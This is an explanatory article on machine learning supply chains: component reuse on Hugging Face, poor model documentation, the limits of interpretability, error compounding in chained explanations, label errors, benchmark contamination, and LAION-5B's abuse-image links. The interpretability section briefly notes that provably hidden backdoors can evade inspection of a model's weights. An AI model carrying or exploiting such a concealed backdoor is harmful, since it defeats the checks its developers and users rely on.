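# Machine learning systems built from components their developers cannot fully inspect or repair

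## What is a machine learning dependency chain?

Machine learning is a way of making software whose behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Few organisations now make a machine learning product from start to finish. Most assemble one from components such as datasets, models, software libraries and online services, which they can obtain separately, usually from somebody else. These components, and the components they rely on in turn, make up the product's dependency chain. Upstream means nearer to a component's origin, and downstream means nearer to the finished product and its users.

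*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an app that transcribes and summarises doctors' visits. One organisation trains a large language model (a model that produces text), the app's developer adapts it, and two unrelated hospitals supply the data for the adaptation. This chain involves four parties, not counting the suppliers of computing power, earlier datasets and other services.

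Suppose a small company builds this product from six components, each with its own history. A speech-to-text service turns the recorded conversation into a transcript, and a language model turns the transcript into a summary. Hospital data adapts the model to clinical language. A framework and a serving library (software that keeps a model running and answers requests to it) do the computing on rented machines.

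| What the company chose | What typically went into it |
|---|---|
| Speech-to-text service | Recordings with matching transcripts; a speech model trained on them; the provider's own libraries and servers |
| Language model | Text datasets, some of them compiled from older datasets; sometimes an earlier model, or text that another model generated; training software |
| Hospital data | Clinicians' notes and recordings; the hospitals' record systems; the people or programs that transcribed the data and removed names |
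| Framework | Numerical libraries; compilers and drivers for graphics chips; smaller packages |
| Serving library | The framework; a library for loading models; web-server packages |
| Rented cloud machines | Processors and their built-in software; an operating system; the provider's software for dividing machines among customers |

The company made the six decisions in the left-hand column but did not choose anything in the right-hand column. Software engineers call the items on the right transitive dependencies, which are components that are present because other components need them. The chain extends beyond the table, since the older datasets had sources too. Stalnaker points out in *An Analysis of the Machine Learning Supply Chain on Hugging Face* that these chains branch and can even loop, as when a model's output joins a dataset that later trains the model's successor.

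Several of the six choices can also depend on the same company. Meta, which makes the Llama language models, also contributes to the framework PyTorch and the serving library vLLM, according to *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025). A company that picked all three would depend on Meta's work for each.

### Training, weights and fine-tuning

A model is a formula with very many adjustable numbers, called weights. It can be written as *f*(*x*; *w*), where *x* is an input, such as a stretch of audio, and *w* is all the weights. During training, a program sets the weights by running the formula on examples, measuring how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusting every weight slightly to reduce the average error. It repeats this until the error stops falling or the budget runs out. The resulting weights, which nobody wrote by hand, determine how the model behaves.

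A pre-trained model is one that someone else has already trained this way. Fine-tuning continues the training from the existing weights, using a smaller dataset chosen for a particular task. The transcription company starts with the language model's published weights and trains them further on pairs of hospital transcripts and summaries. Because this can change any weight slightly, the original developer's contribution and the hospitals' are not stored separately in the resulting file.

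Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Artifacts and Security Risks*, describe four ways developers reuse an existing model to make a new one. They can adapt it to a new task, for example by fine-tuning; use it to generate or label data for other models; compress it by storing its weights less precisely or deleting some of them; or train a smaller model to imitate it, which is called distillation. In each case, the old model becomes an upstream component of the new one.

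A framework is a software library in which developers write, train or run models. The best known are PyTorch and TensorFlow. A framework does the arithmetic, calculates whether to raise or lower each weight during training, and passes the heavy computation to graphics chips. A model hub is a website where people share and download models and datasets. Jiang and colleagues compared eight hubs and sorted them by whether anyone, only approved contributors, or only the owner's staff may contribute. Hugging Face, the largest, is open to anyone.

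### Three ways to obtain a component

A developer can install a library, download a model's weights, or call a hosted model, and ends up holding something different in each case.

Installing a library is the oldest of the three and has the best tools. The developer lists the library in a file called a manifest, and a program called a package manager downloads it, along with every other library it requires, to the developer's own machine. If the code is open source, the developer can read it, change it and keep an old copy for as long as it is useful, though hardly anyone reads all of the code.

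Downloading weights takes even less effort. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one line of code loads a multilingual language model by name from Hugging Face, and a second loads the matching tokenizer, which cuts text into the units the model processes. Models whose weights can be downloaded like this are called open-weight models. The developer can then run the model offline indefinitely and fine-tune it, but has no account of why the weights have the values they have. Publishers can release weights without releasing the training data or training code, and the weights cannot be read as instructions the way source code can.

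A hosted model stays on its provider's computers. The transcription company sends a recording of a patient's voice to the provider over the internet and gets text back. The company has an account, an access key, some documentation and a contract. It can see the inputs and outputs, but the provider controls the processing in between. Some providers will fine-tune a hosted model on a customer's data, but even then the customer may not receive the weights.

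The same model can fall into either of the last two categories. Cloud firms run open-weight models as paid services, and their customers hold no more of the model than customers of a closed service, though they could download the weights and stop using the service. The other two components in the example, hospital data and rented machines, fit the scheme loosely. The data arrives as files, much as weights do. The machines stay with their owner, but the company controls most of the software on them.

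### How reuse became normal

Early machine learning had short dependency chains. According to Hopkins and colleagues, a single organisation, often a single researcher, would collect the data and choose, train and test the model.

Data was the first component that developers began to get from outside sources. Collecting, cleaning and labelling thousands or millions of examples is expensive, and shared datasets such as WordNet (relations between English words), MNIST (handwritten digits) and ImageNet (labelled photographs) let researchers skip that work. Libraries of datasets and marketplaces such as Mechanical Turk, where developers could pay strangers to label examples, followed.

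Developers next began to rely on others for training. Transfer learning, which includes fine-tuning, let researchers start from a model that already performed well on a related task. Image models trained on ImageNet, for example, were a good starting point for many other image tasks. Hubs for sharing such models appeared from 2018, according to Jiang and colleagues. Developers could also avoid training altogether by calling a cloud service for predictions, or use tools that select and train a model automatically.

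Outsourcing sped up after 2022, when general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini could summarise, translate, classify and answer questions with little or no adaptation. A business could build on one of these models without owning a research group. Hopkins and colleagues describe a process that many chains now follow, in which somebody trains a base model on a large dataset and somebody else fine-tunes it on specialised data to make a product. Earlier kinds of outsourcing removed one laborious step from a project that the developer otherwise ran, whereas in these chains most of what the product can do comes from upstream.

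Developers have good reasons to build on other people's models. Jiang and colleagues point to the expense of training and evaluating large models, the difficulty of reproducing published ones, and the carbon emissions, all of which organisations can share by sharing the result. Reuse also lets organisations specialise. A speech company can spend years on accents and bad microphones, while a hospital has clinical records that no speech company could collect. Small developers also get better models than they could afford to build. Without somebody else's language model, the transcription company would have a much worse one of its own, or no product. Hopkins and colleagues, who go on to study what goes wrong in these chains, nevertheless call the fragmentation a natural shift and a sign of a healthy industry, which seems right but incomplete.

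### The size of the hubs

Jiang and colleagues counted 60,904 public models on Hugging Face in 2022, and Stalnaker collected 760,460 in July 2024. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,669,509 as of 28 February 2026, more than a fortyfold increase in under four years. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, gives the latest figure, more than 3 million models, and says over 200,000 companies use the site. Huang is an interested party because he is chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, which agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion.

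Most of these models are probably not components of anything. To study popularity, Wu and colleagues excluded models less than 180 days old and repositories smaller than 300 mebibytes, many of which contain no model files. Of the remaining 967,002, only 66,909, about 7%, had two or more "likes". Likes are a weak measure of use, and automated systems download models without leaving any, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the raw total mostly reflects how easy it has become to publish a model.

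Declared links between components are better evidence of reuse. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse*, took a snapshot of the site on 3 February 2026, when it had 2,556,240 models and 810,087 datasets. (Huang gives a figure of 500,000 datasets seven months later but no method, so the earlier count, which comes from the site's public records, deserves more trust.) They found 741,419 links in which a model names another as its technical source, meaning that its maker fine-tuned, merged or compressed that other model, and 443,040 links from a model to a dataset. One model can name several sources, so at most 29% of the models declared a parent. The true share of models with a parent is likely higher, since publishers don't have to declare one.

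Some chains run through several models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that 7% of model downloads on Hugging Face are of models made by modifying an original in two or more rounds. A developer who downloads one of these relies on at least three sets of decisions about training, merging or compression, possibly made by three parties who have never been in contact.

### Pre-trained models inside open-source projects

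Hub statistics count downloads but don't show how the models are used afterwards, so Yasmin and colleagues read the code of projects that use pre-trained models. They started from a collection of 28,575 repositories on GitHub, the code-sharing site, that load models from Hugging Face or PyTorch Hub. They kept those with at least 100 stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes), drew a random sample of 650, and discarded tutorials, toolkits and similar projects. This left 401 applications that rely on a pre-trained model for some of their main functions. In each application, they used an automatic search to find the lines that load a model and trace outward through the code that calls them, and they checked by hand where the search fell short.

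The 401 projects used 381 different models. Slightly over half, 208, used more than one. In 149 projects, some of the models were interchangeable, so the user could pick a larger or smaller model for the same job. In 92, the models were complementary, with separate jobs, such as one for speech and another for text. Some projects had both arrangements. The transcription tool's speech service and language model are complementary. They also form what Yasmin and colleagues call a feature handoff, in which one model's output becomes the next one's input. A small change in the first model's output can disrupt the second, even if nobody has changed the second model.

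Developers adapted models much more often than they used them unchanged. They added or replaced final layers, removed parts, or copied the weights into a structure of their own. Reuse therefore saves only some of the work, and each adapted model is a new component that someone has to track.

Only 85 of the 401 projects declared every model they used in a configuration file or in the README, the introductory document that comes with the code. Another 80 mentioned some but not all of their models outside the source code, and the remaining 236 named them only in the source code. Projects with several models were less likely to declare them all (28 of 208) than projects with a single model were to declare theirs (57 of 193). Developers list libraries in a manifest because the package manager will not fetch them otherwise, but no widely adopted equivalent exists for models.

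Yasmin and colleagues propose the name "Software Dependencies 2.0" for components whose behaviour comes from learned weights rather than written code. They concede that the distinction is not sharp, since ordinary libraries can also behave randomly or interact in complicated ways. They claim only that these difficulties routinely occur together in models. The poor record-keeping supports this claim, but it may be due as much to missing tools as to the nature of models, since a manifest for models is not hard to imagine.

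The sample consists of popular open-source projects as they stood in February 2024, and older language and image models dominate it. It excludes hosted models, so it doesn't show how the transcription company's speech service would appear in a project's records. Commercial developers may also be more or less careful than the developers of these projects.

The rarest practice in the sample was version pinning, which means fixing the exact version of a component so that it cannot change unnoticed. The publisher of a model on Hugging Face can upload new weights under the old name, and code that loads the model by name alone will fetch the current weights. Adding a version identifier to the line that loads the model prevents this. Yasmin and colleagues found version identifiers in 47 of the 401 projects, about 12%. They did not examine every place where a version might be recorded, such as packaged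 copies of a project's software environment, so the true figure could be somewhat higher. They also note that developers seldom report problems with model versions, and suggest that the risk may be latent. If the transcription company worked as most of these projects did, it would record the name of its language model only in its source code, without a version.

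## How much of a component can a developer inspect?

If the transcription company kept better records than most open-source projects do, it would know the name and version of every model it used. It would still have to find out what each component does, and how much it could learn by inspecting a component would depend on which parts of that component it had.

When an open-source library misbehaves, an engineer can pause it at any line, see the values at that point and trace the fault to a particular instruction. An open-weight model also comes with readable code, but that code only gives the order of the arithmetic. Two models can share all of it and still behave quite differently because their weights differ. With a hosted model, the customer gets neither the code nor the weights.

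| | Open-source library | Open-weight model | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer can read | All the instructions | The code that runs the model, and the weights as numbers | Documentation |
| What the developer can see while it runs | Every intermediate value, usually with a name | Every intermediate value, mostly without a meaning | The input and the output |
| What a new version reveals | Which lines changed | Which weights changed | Whatever the provider announces |
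| How many tests the developer can run | Any number | Any number | As many as it can pay for |

Developers increasingly work with the kind of component described in the right-hand column. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), citing Stanford's annual AI Index, reports that most of the notable models of 2025 were released without their training code, and that access over the internet was the most common form of release. Publishers of open-weight models also withhold a lot. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source. None included the "data recipe" that the definition requires, an account of the training data that would let someone else build an equivalent model. Publishers mostly withhold this material by choice, and the same report describes a Swiss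 public consortium that released a model's weights, data and training code together.

### Why weights do not reveal behaviour

The effect of one weight in a model can depend on the others. For example, the model *f*(*x*) = *a* × max(0, *b* × *x*) has two weights, *a* and *b*. If *a* = 2 and *b* = 3, the model multiplies any positive input by 6. It does the same if *a* = 6 and *b* = 1, so the 3 has no meaning on its own. In a language model, the effect of each weight depends on billions of others.

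An engineer with enough patience could do a large model's arithmetic by hand for one sentence and get the right output, but the calculation would not show what the model does with the next sentence. One line of source code, by contrast, can cover a whole class of cases. An engineer who reads the instruction "reject any record without a date" in a program knows what happens to every undated record, including those nobody has tried. Weights contain no such statements, so developers learn about a model mainly by running it.

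Testing covers very little of what a model might receive. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of twenty words. Most are nonsense, but there are still far too many sensible ones to test. If the transcription company checks its model on a thousand visits, it learns how the model handles similar visits, but it may not learn how the model handles different ones.

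### What interpretability tools add

Interpretability researchers try to describe a model's internal calculations in terms that people can understand. They train probes, which are small classifiers, on a model's intermediate values to test whether those values contain certain information, such as who is speaking. They also use sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that split the intermediate values into many "features", only a few of which are active at once. Researchers label each feature by reading the passages that activate it. They can also suppress or replace some of the values and see whether the output changes.

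If the transcription company's summaries sometimes attribute the patient's words to the doctor, an engineer could use these tools to look for features that track the speaker, suppress them, and see whether the error becomes more or less common. But a successful probe shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it. People guess the features' labels from examples, and the features don't account for the whole calculation. An intervention tests one idea on the inputs the engineer chose. An engineer can therefore use the tools to support or weaken a particular explanation, but not to certify that a model has no other unwanted behaviour. Cryptographers have proved that an attacker can hide some backdoors even from an inspector who has the weights. All of these tools need the model's intermediate values, so a hosted model's customers can't use them unless the provider grants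 special access.

Few developers look inside the models they use. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 people who publish language models on Hugging Face and 95 who use such models in software on GitHub. In the survey, 24.0% of the publishers and 14.7% of the users said they verified a base model by auditing it manually or inspecting its weights. More relied on the labels and descriptions on Hugging Face (60.0% of publishers and 40.0% of users), academic papers (56.0% and 34.7%) or the publisher's reputation (48.0% and 24.2%).

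### The chain as a graph

A component is harder to inspect when other components were used to make it. To define this difficulty, Hopkins and colleagues describe a chain of components as a directed graph, *G* = (*V*, *E*). Each node in *V* is a component, and *E* contains an arrow from one component to another if somebody used the first directly to make the second. The first is then a parent of the second. A component's ancestors are its parents, their parents, and so on. Each component *v* also has a function *h*ᵥ, which represents the operation that turned its parents into *v*.

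The parents of the transcription company's summarising model are the base language model *b* and the datasets *c* and *d* from the two hospitals. The model can be written as *v* = *h*ᵥ(*b*, *c*, *d*), where *h*ᵥ is the fine-tuning. Hopkins and colleagues restrict their analysis to models and datasets, so the graph does not include the framework or the rented machines.

They use the graph to define non-modularity, which means that one cannot tell from the finished model which ancestor caused a behaviour. Formally, a component is non-modular if two different sets of operations for the component and its ancestors, (*h*ᵥ, *h*ₐ, …) and (*h*ᵥ′, *h*ₐ′, …), would give it the same behaviour. Suppose the company's summaries sometimes leave out a medicine's dose. The base model may have learned from news summaries that omit numbers. Or clinicians at one hospital may record doses on a separate form,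 so the example summaries from that hospital never include them. Either history could produce the same omissions, and the company cannot tell from the model which one did.

Taken literally, the formal condition is easy to meet, since two different ordinary programs can also behave identically. In practice, ordinary software differs because its libraries remain separate after assembly, so an engineer can remove one and see whether the fault disappears. To test whether a hospital's data caused a fault, the company would have to repeat the fine-tuning without that data, and do this separately for each hospital whose data it suspected. It cannot repeat the base model's training because it has neither the training data nor the money.

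Hopkins and colleagues assume that a developer knows its ancestors up to *m* steps away, and define hidden interactions as links between ancestors farther away than that. If *m* = 1, the transcription company knows only its direct suppliers. Suppose one of the hospitals released an archive of anonymised notes years ago, and somebody copied it into a text dataset that later trained the base model. The hospital now builds the company's fine-tuning dataset from the same archive. The archive and the text dataset are each two steps from the product, so the company does not know that one went into the other. It sets aside some of the hospital's notes as a test, and the model does well on them partly because the base model has seen them before. The company will therefore overestimate how well the model will summarise new patients' visits.

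Both suppliers acted reasonably in this example, and a developer who inspected either component alone would probably have missed the problem. Developers do not seem to worry much about such links between components. When Ajibode and colleagues asked for the three biggest risks of reusing a model, 16.0% of publishers and 6.3% of users picked hidden or undocumented upstream dependencies.

### Passing explanations down the chain

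A developer that cannot inspect an upstream model might ask its supplier for an explanation. Hopkins and colleagues study what happens when every supplier in a chain explains its model honestly. Their example is a hiring tool that receives scores from other companies' models, which have processed the applicant's documents. The employer has to explain how each fact about the applicant affected the decision.

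They assume that each supplier provides a local linear explanation, which is a table of slopes. It records roughly how much each output would change if each input changed slightly. For a model *g* and an input *z*, it is the table *W* that minimises the average of

‖*g*(*z* + *δu*) − *g*(*z*) − *W*ᵀ*u*‖²

over random small steps *u*, where *δ* sets the size of the neighbourhood. As *δ* shrinks, *W* approaches the model's table of derivatives, apart from a scaling factor. LIME, a widely used explanation method, estimates such a table by querying the model at many points near *z* and fitting a linear function to the results. With a limited number of queries, the estimate always has some error.

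The developer combines the tables using the chain rule from calculus. If one more year of experience raises an upstream score by 2, and each point of that score raises the hiring tool's output by 3, that year raises the output by 6. With many inputs and outputs, the developer multiplies whole tables instead of single numbers, which also multiplies the errors in them.

Number the models in a single line of suppliers from 1, the farthest upstream, to *d*, the product. Let *e*(*n*) be the expected squared error in the combined explanation after model *n*. Part of this error comes from upstream, after model *n*'s own slopes have enlarged or reduced it. The rest is new, and comes from multiplying the upstream explanation by an imperfect estimate of model *n*'s slopes. The proof shows that

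*e*(*n*) ≤ *A* × *e*(*n* − 1) + *B*, where *A* = *C*₁ + *kσ*² and *B* = *C*₂*kσ*².

Here *σ*² is the variance of the error in each entry of a supplier's table, and *k* is the number of outputs each model has. *C*₁ limits how strongly any one model can amplify a small change (it is a limit on the square of the amplification), and *C*₂ limits the squared size of the true explanation at any point in the chain. Applying the inequality again and again gives the theorem:

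*e*(*d*) ≤ *A*ᵈ⁻¹ × *e*(1) + *B* × (1 + *A* + *A*² + … + *A*ᵈ⁻²).

If *A* is greater than 1, this limit grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

The theorem assumes that every model is smooth near the input, that *δ* is close to zero, and that the limits *C*₁ and *C*₂ hold throughout the chain. It also assumes that the suppliers' errors are random, average zero, have the same variance and do not depend on anything upstream. Giving every model the same number of outputs only simplifies the formula. The printed theorem also requires the models' inputs to average zero, but the proof applies this condition to the accumulated errors instead.

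Suppose every model in a chain receives ten numbers and passes them on unchanged. The true explanation is a ten-by-ten table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its squared size is 10. If each supplier estimates every entry with a typical error of 0.1, then *k* = 10, *σ*² = 0.01, *C*₁ = 1 and *C*₂ = 10, so *A* = 1.1 and *B* = 1. The first supplier's table has 100 entries, each with an expected squared error of 0.01, so *e*(1) = 1, or 10% of the true explanation's squared size. After two models the error is 1.1 × 1 + 1 = 2.1, or 21%. It reaches 33% after three models, 61% after five and 159% after ten, when the explanation is mostly noise. The limit here is also the exact expected error.

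The growth is exponential only if *A* is greater than 1. If every model damped its inputs enough, *A* would be less than 1 and the limit would level off. That would not help the employer much, because the true explanation would shrink too. If each model in the illustration multiplied its inputs by about 0.71, making *C*₁ = 0.5, the error relative to the true explanation would grow faster than before, to 149% after five models.

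A more serious objection is that the developer may not need its suppliers' explanations. It could treat the whole chain as one model, change the original input many times and watch the final output. Hopkins and colleagues accept this but assume developers would avoid it, because LIME typically needs hundreds or thousands of queries, which could raise the fees for calling upstream models by orders of magnitude. The theorem therefore matters less as prices fall. It also does not apply directly to the transcription tool, because the speech service outputs text. A word cannot change by a small amount, so the smoothness assumption fails.

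Hopkins and colleagues conclude that a law requiring explanations would have to limit the depth and width of the chain, or require greater accuracy from suppliers as the chain grows. Real suppliers may also do worse than the theorem assumes, since their errors may all be in the same direction and so fail to average out.

### Testing the theorem in simulation

Hopkins and colleagues also simulated chains shaped like trees instead of a single line of suppliers. In these chains, each model has several parents, and each parent has several of its own. Every model was a small neural network with three layers, and models farther upstream were larger and had more training. Each input was a list of twelve artificially generated numbers, which every model received along with its parents' outputs. The researchers ran 50 trials for each setting. In each trial, they explained the chain's outputs for 100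 inputs in two ways, by applying LIME to the whole chain and by combining separate explanations of the individual models.

The two explanations were compared in three ways. Cosine similarity measures how closely they agree on the relative importance of the inputs. Mean squared error measures the size of the difference between them. Recourse error measures how much more a rejected applicant would have to change to reverse the decision by following the combined explanation instead of the one for the whole chain.

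Similarity fell with deeper trees and more parents per model. The squared error rose at the median and for the worst-explained tenth of inputs, but for the best-explained tenth it was tiny and seemed to fall slightly. Applicants following the combined explanation consistently had farther to go. In the hiring example, an applicant might spend a year on a qualification that mattered less than the explanation suggested.

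These results are better evidence for the direction of the effect the theorem predicts than for its size. Hopkins and colleagues concede that the training conditions were not necessarily realistic, but argue that this is unimportant because they were testing explanations, not predictions. That is a fair point, but large models trained on real data may be more or less smooth than small ones trained on artificial data, and smoothness affects how well a linear explanation works. LIME also had only 50 or 100 samples for each explanation, fewer than the hundreds or thousands that the same paper describes as typical. This made the explanation of the whole chain, which was the standard of comparison, a rough estimate, so some of the measured difference must come from noise in it.

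### What suppliers disclose

A developer who can't read a model's behaviour from its weights, or get a reliable explanation from its supplier, depends on documentation. The best evidence of how much the largest suppliers disclose is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scored 13 companies on 100 questions about their disclosures. The questions cover how a company made its main model, the model itself, and what happens after release. The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

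The average obscures the answers that matter most to developers building on these models. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so developers cannot rule out that published scores come from contaminated tests of the kind described above. Six companies, Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI, earned no points for information about the model, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary. One of the four questions in that group is which earlier models the company used to make this one, so customers of those six companies could not trace even the models used directly to make the one they were paying for.

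Developers that publish their models' weights tend to disclose more, but not always. The five open-weight developers in the Index outscored the eight others in all three areas. Among those five, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open-weight models have far more influence, averaged 30. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned around five times as many points as the rest on questions about how they made their models. Their customers may be asking for this information, but IBM and its peers may also disclose more because they have less to lose by it.

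The average was 58 in 2024, but the drop exaggerates the decline in disclosure because Wan and colleagues replaced many of the questions and raised the standard for others. Some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power and energy behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025, even though its overall disclosure was among the best. The 2025 scores describe models such as OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 and Llama 4, which their makers have since replaced.

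Secrecy may explain what the large companies leave out, but smaller publishers on the hub seem to leave gaps mainly because documentation is tedious and nobody requires it. In the survey by Ajibode and colleagues, only 22.0% of publishers said they fully documented more than four-fifths of their models. About 65% said that time pressure often or always got in the way, and about 40% blamed the difficulty of capturing every technical detail. Only about one in eight cited competition.

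Even when documentation is complete, information can be hard to find. The survey asked where twenty kinds of information belong, and publishers and users gave significantly different answers for sixteen of them. For example, 67.5% of publishers put training settings in the README, while 42.0% of users expected a separate configuration file. When users cannot find what they need, they search GitHub and research papers, run small experiments, or choose another model.

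In a survey, only 27.9% of publishers and 31.4% of users had traced a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent. Respondents most often blamed undocumented base models and information scattered across several sites. One publisher said that "we often don't even know what is in the base models". Response rates were about 7% among publishers and 5% among users. People who answer unpaid questionnaires about documentation may care about it more than most, in which case the true figures for tracing are lower.

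### Reconstructing a model's ancestry

Developers can guess some of the missing information from what publishers have to provide. In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026), Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues studied 317,133 language models on Hugging Face. Publishers had not stated a licence for more than half of the models, and for more than half they had not stated how the model was derived from a parent, such as by fine-tuning or merging. But nearly every model that works with Hugging Face's standard loading software has a configuration file, because the software needs it to build the network before loading the weights.

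Changes to a model leave traces in its settings file. Derived models often lack general text-generation settings that their parents had, such as "temperature", which controls randomness, and have new settings for a particular task or form of compression. Researchers used the names of the settings, without their values, and the tags on each model's page to train classifiers on labelled models and predict the labels missing from others. The classifiers identified a model's type with 97.7% accuracy and its task with 91.3%.

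Using only the declared labels, the researchers could trace how models were derived along 31,795 chains. With the predicted labels, they could trace 131,788, about four times as many. Fine-tuning turned out to be much more common than the declared labels indicated. The share of licence sequences with a conflict rose only slightly, from 34.8% to 36.8%, and the most common conflict was a model licensed for commercial use whose parent was not. A company choosing a base model for a transcription tool it plans to sell would want to know about such a conflict.

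The method predicts how a model was derived from a parent that is already on record, so it would not reveal a parent that the publisher never named. It also gives an answer for every model, however unusual, but the researchers could check its answers only for models whose publishers had supplied labels. Publishers who leave the fields blank may work differently. Predicting a licence from patterns in a configuration file is weaker still, because a licence is permission that somebody has to grant.

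If a model's parent is undocumented, a developer can sometimes identify it by comparing the two models' weights. Light fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly, so a derived model usually stays recognisably close to its source. This comparison doesn't work for distillation, because the new model can start from unrelated weights.

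## Which faults come from shared datasets and pre-trained models?

Most faults in shared data are accidents. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) lists kinds of faults in Hugging Face datasets, including files that will not load, missing entries, irrelevant text and wrong labels. Wrong labels are harder to notice than files that will not load because training still runs normally and the model learns the wrong answers.

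### Wrong labels in test sets

A label is the desired answer for an example, such as "tiger" for a photograph of a tiger. Developers have long known that training labels contain mistakes, but they tend to treat test labels as correct. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimates that, on average, at least 3.3% of the test labels in ten widely used datasets of images, text and sound were wrong.

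Some of the datasets have millions of examples, so the researchers used models to find labels that were likely to be wrong. For each dataset, a model predicted the labels of examples it had not been trained on. The researchers compared these predictions with the given labels to estimate how many labels were wrong, then flagged that many examples, starting with those where the model most strongly preferred a different label. Five paid workers reviewed each flagged example, or a sample of them in the two largest datasets. An example counted as an error if fewer than three workers accepted the given label. On average, 51% of the flagged examples were errors. The 3.3% is a minimum because nobody checked the unflagged examples.

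The error rates ranged from 0.15% for MNIST's handwritten digits to about 10% for QuickDraw, a collection of doodles. In AudioSet, the only sound dataset of the ten, the rate was 1.35%. The workers confirmed 2,916 errors among 50,000 ImageNet photographs, or about 6%. A majority of workers agreed on a better label for 1,428 of these. For the other 1,488, they thought that both labels applied or that neither did, or they could not agree. About half of the ImageNet errors are therefore better evidence of blurred categories than of careless labelling.

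Correcting the labels did not change how the models ranked overall. On the mislabelled photographs alone, however, larger models scored higher than smaller ones against the original labels but lower against the corrected ones. People make labelling mistakes in patterns (they are more likely to label a tiger as a cheetah than as a CD player), so the same mistakes occur in the training data and the test data. A large model can learn these mistakes and score higher on the test by repeating them. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that ResNet-18, a small image model, would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on corrected ImageNet labels if the prevalence of mislabelled examples rose by 6%. They point out that the datasets companies use often contain more labelling mistakes than the famous ones.

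The transcription company could easily make this mistake. If one hospital's typists regularly write one medicine's name in place of a similar-sounding one, the error will be in both the fine-tuning data and any test set the company holds back. A model that has learned the typists' error will score higher than one that transcribes the word correctly, so the company may choose it.

Copies of the same dataset can also differ without anybody noticing. Iris, a small table of flower measurements, is one of the most used datasets in the field, and it had been used for years before researchers discovered that several versions existed with different measurements for some of the same flowers. Published results on Iris are therefore not necessarily comparable, and *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) uses the case to argue for giving datasets version numbers.

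### Faults copied between datasets

Dataset makers often build on earlier datasets, so an error in one can reappear in others. Few makers record these links in machine-readable form. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* examined 2,406 datasets that such applications use and could identify links for only 68.

*Tracing the Roots* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2026) used datasets' written documentation to find which earlier datasets had gone into them. The study started from 83 popular datasets for post-training, the stage in which developers turn a raw language model into one that follows instructions or solves problems. Language models read each dataset's introductory file, papers and blog posts, noted the earlier datasets it drew on, and repeated the search for those. People reviewed the doubtful cases. The 83 datasets led to 430, with 971 links between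 them. Mathematics datasets had the longest ancestries, because their makers keep reusing the same few collections of problems.

In one dataset, open-instruct-v1, 46.48% of the entries were redundant because the same source had entered it by more than one route. Nineteen of the 83 datasets contained questions from benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. Caco-1.3M, for example, contains 37.95% of the questions in the mathematics benchmark Omni-Math, which its makers added unknowingly when they included other datasets. Anyone who trains a model on Caco-1.3M and tests it on Omni-Math will overestimate the model's ability. This is a real case of what Hopkins and colleagues call a hidden interaction.

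The search can find only links that somebody wrote down, and the language models may have misread some documents. The true number of links is probably higher than 971, particularly for poorly documented datasets.

### Illegal images in LAION-5B

Some faults make a dataset unlawful to hold. LAION-5B is a list of more than 5 billion image addresses with captions, which the non-profit LAION compiled from the public web. Developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, an image generator. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, December 2023) reported that the list included addresses for many hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse.

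Thiel, who worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, checked the listed images without looking at them. He mainly compared their hashes, which are short fingerprints that a program calculates from a file, with those in child-protection organisations' databases. He also searched for images that closely resembled the matches, and outside organisations verified the new candidates. The observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* adds that some of the material came from mainstream social media sites.

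LAION had filtered its list before publishing it, but *Multimodal datasets* (2021), an audit of the list's smaller predecessor, had warned two years before Thiel's report of serious problems in how LAION released and distributed such data. LAION withdrew LAION-5B on the day of the report and released a cleaned version the following August. LAION (2024) says that it removed 2,236 suspect links, including the 1,008 that Thiel had found to be live. It calls this an upper bound on the known material, since many of the addresses had probably stopped working. The links made up about four in every 10 million entries, which helps to explain how they got past the filters, since even a filter that is almost always accurate can miss thousands of images in a list this long.

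### Copies and models after a withdrawal

When LAION withdrew the list, everyone who had already downloaded the images still had them. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset certainly had illegal images, unless they had taken extraordinary measures to avoid it. LAION asked these people to delete or clean their copies, but they had to do it themselves. They can compare their copies with the new list and remove everything that is not on it. LAION also removed tens of millions of other entries that its filters marked as suspicious, so they cannot tell from the comparison which entries were illegal.

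Deleting images does not change models that have already learned from them. A developer would have to retrain the model or try to make it unlearn the material. According to Fortune (2023), the Stanford Internet Observatory wanted an older version of Stable Diffusion to disappear from nearly all of the internet, and Thiel said legitimate platforms could stop offering it for download. That would reduce new copies, but people who already had the weights could keep using them and building other models from them.

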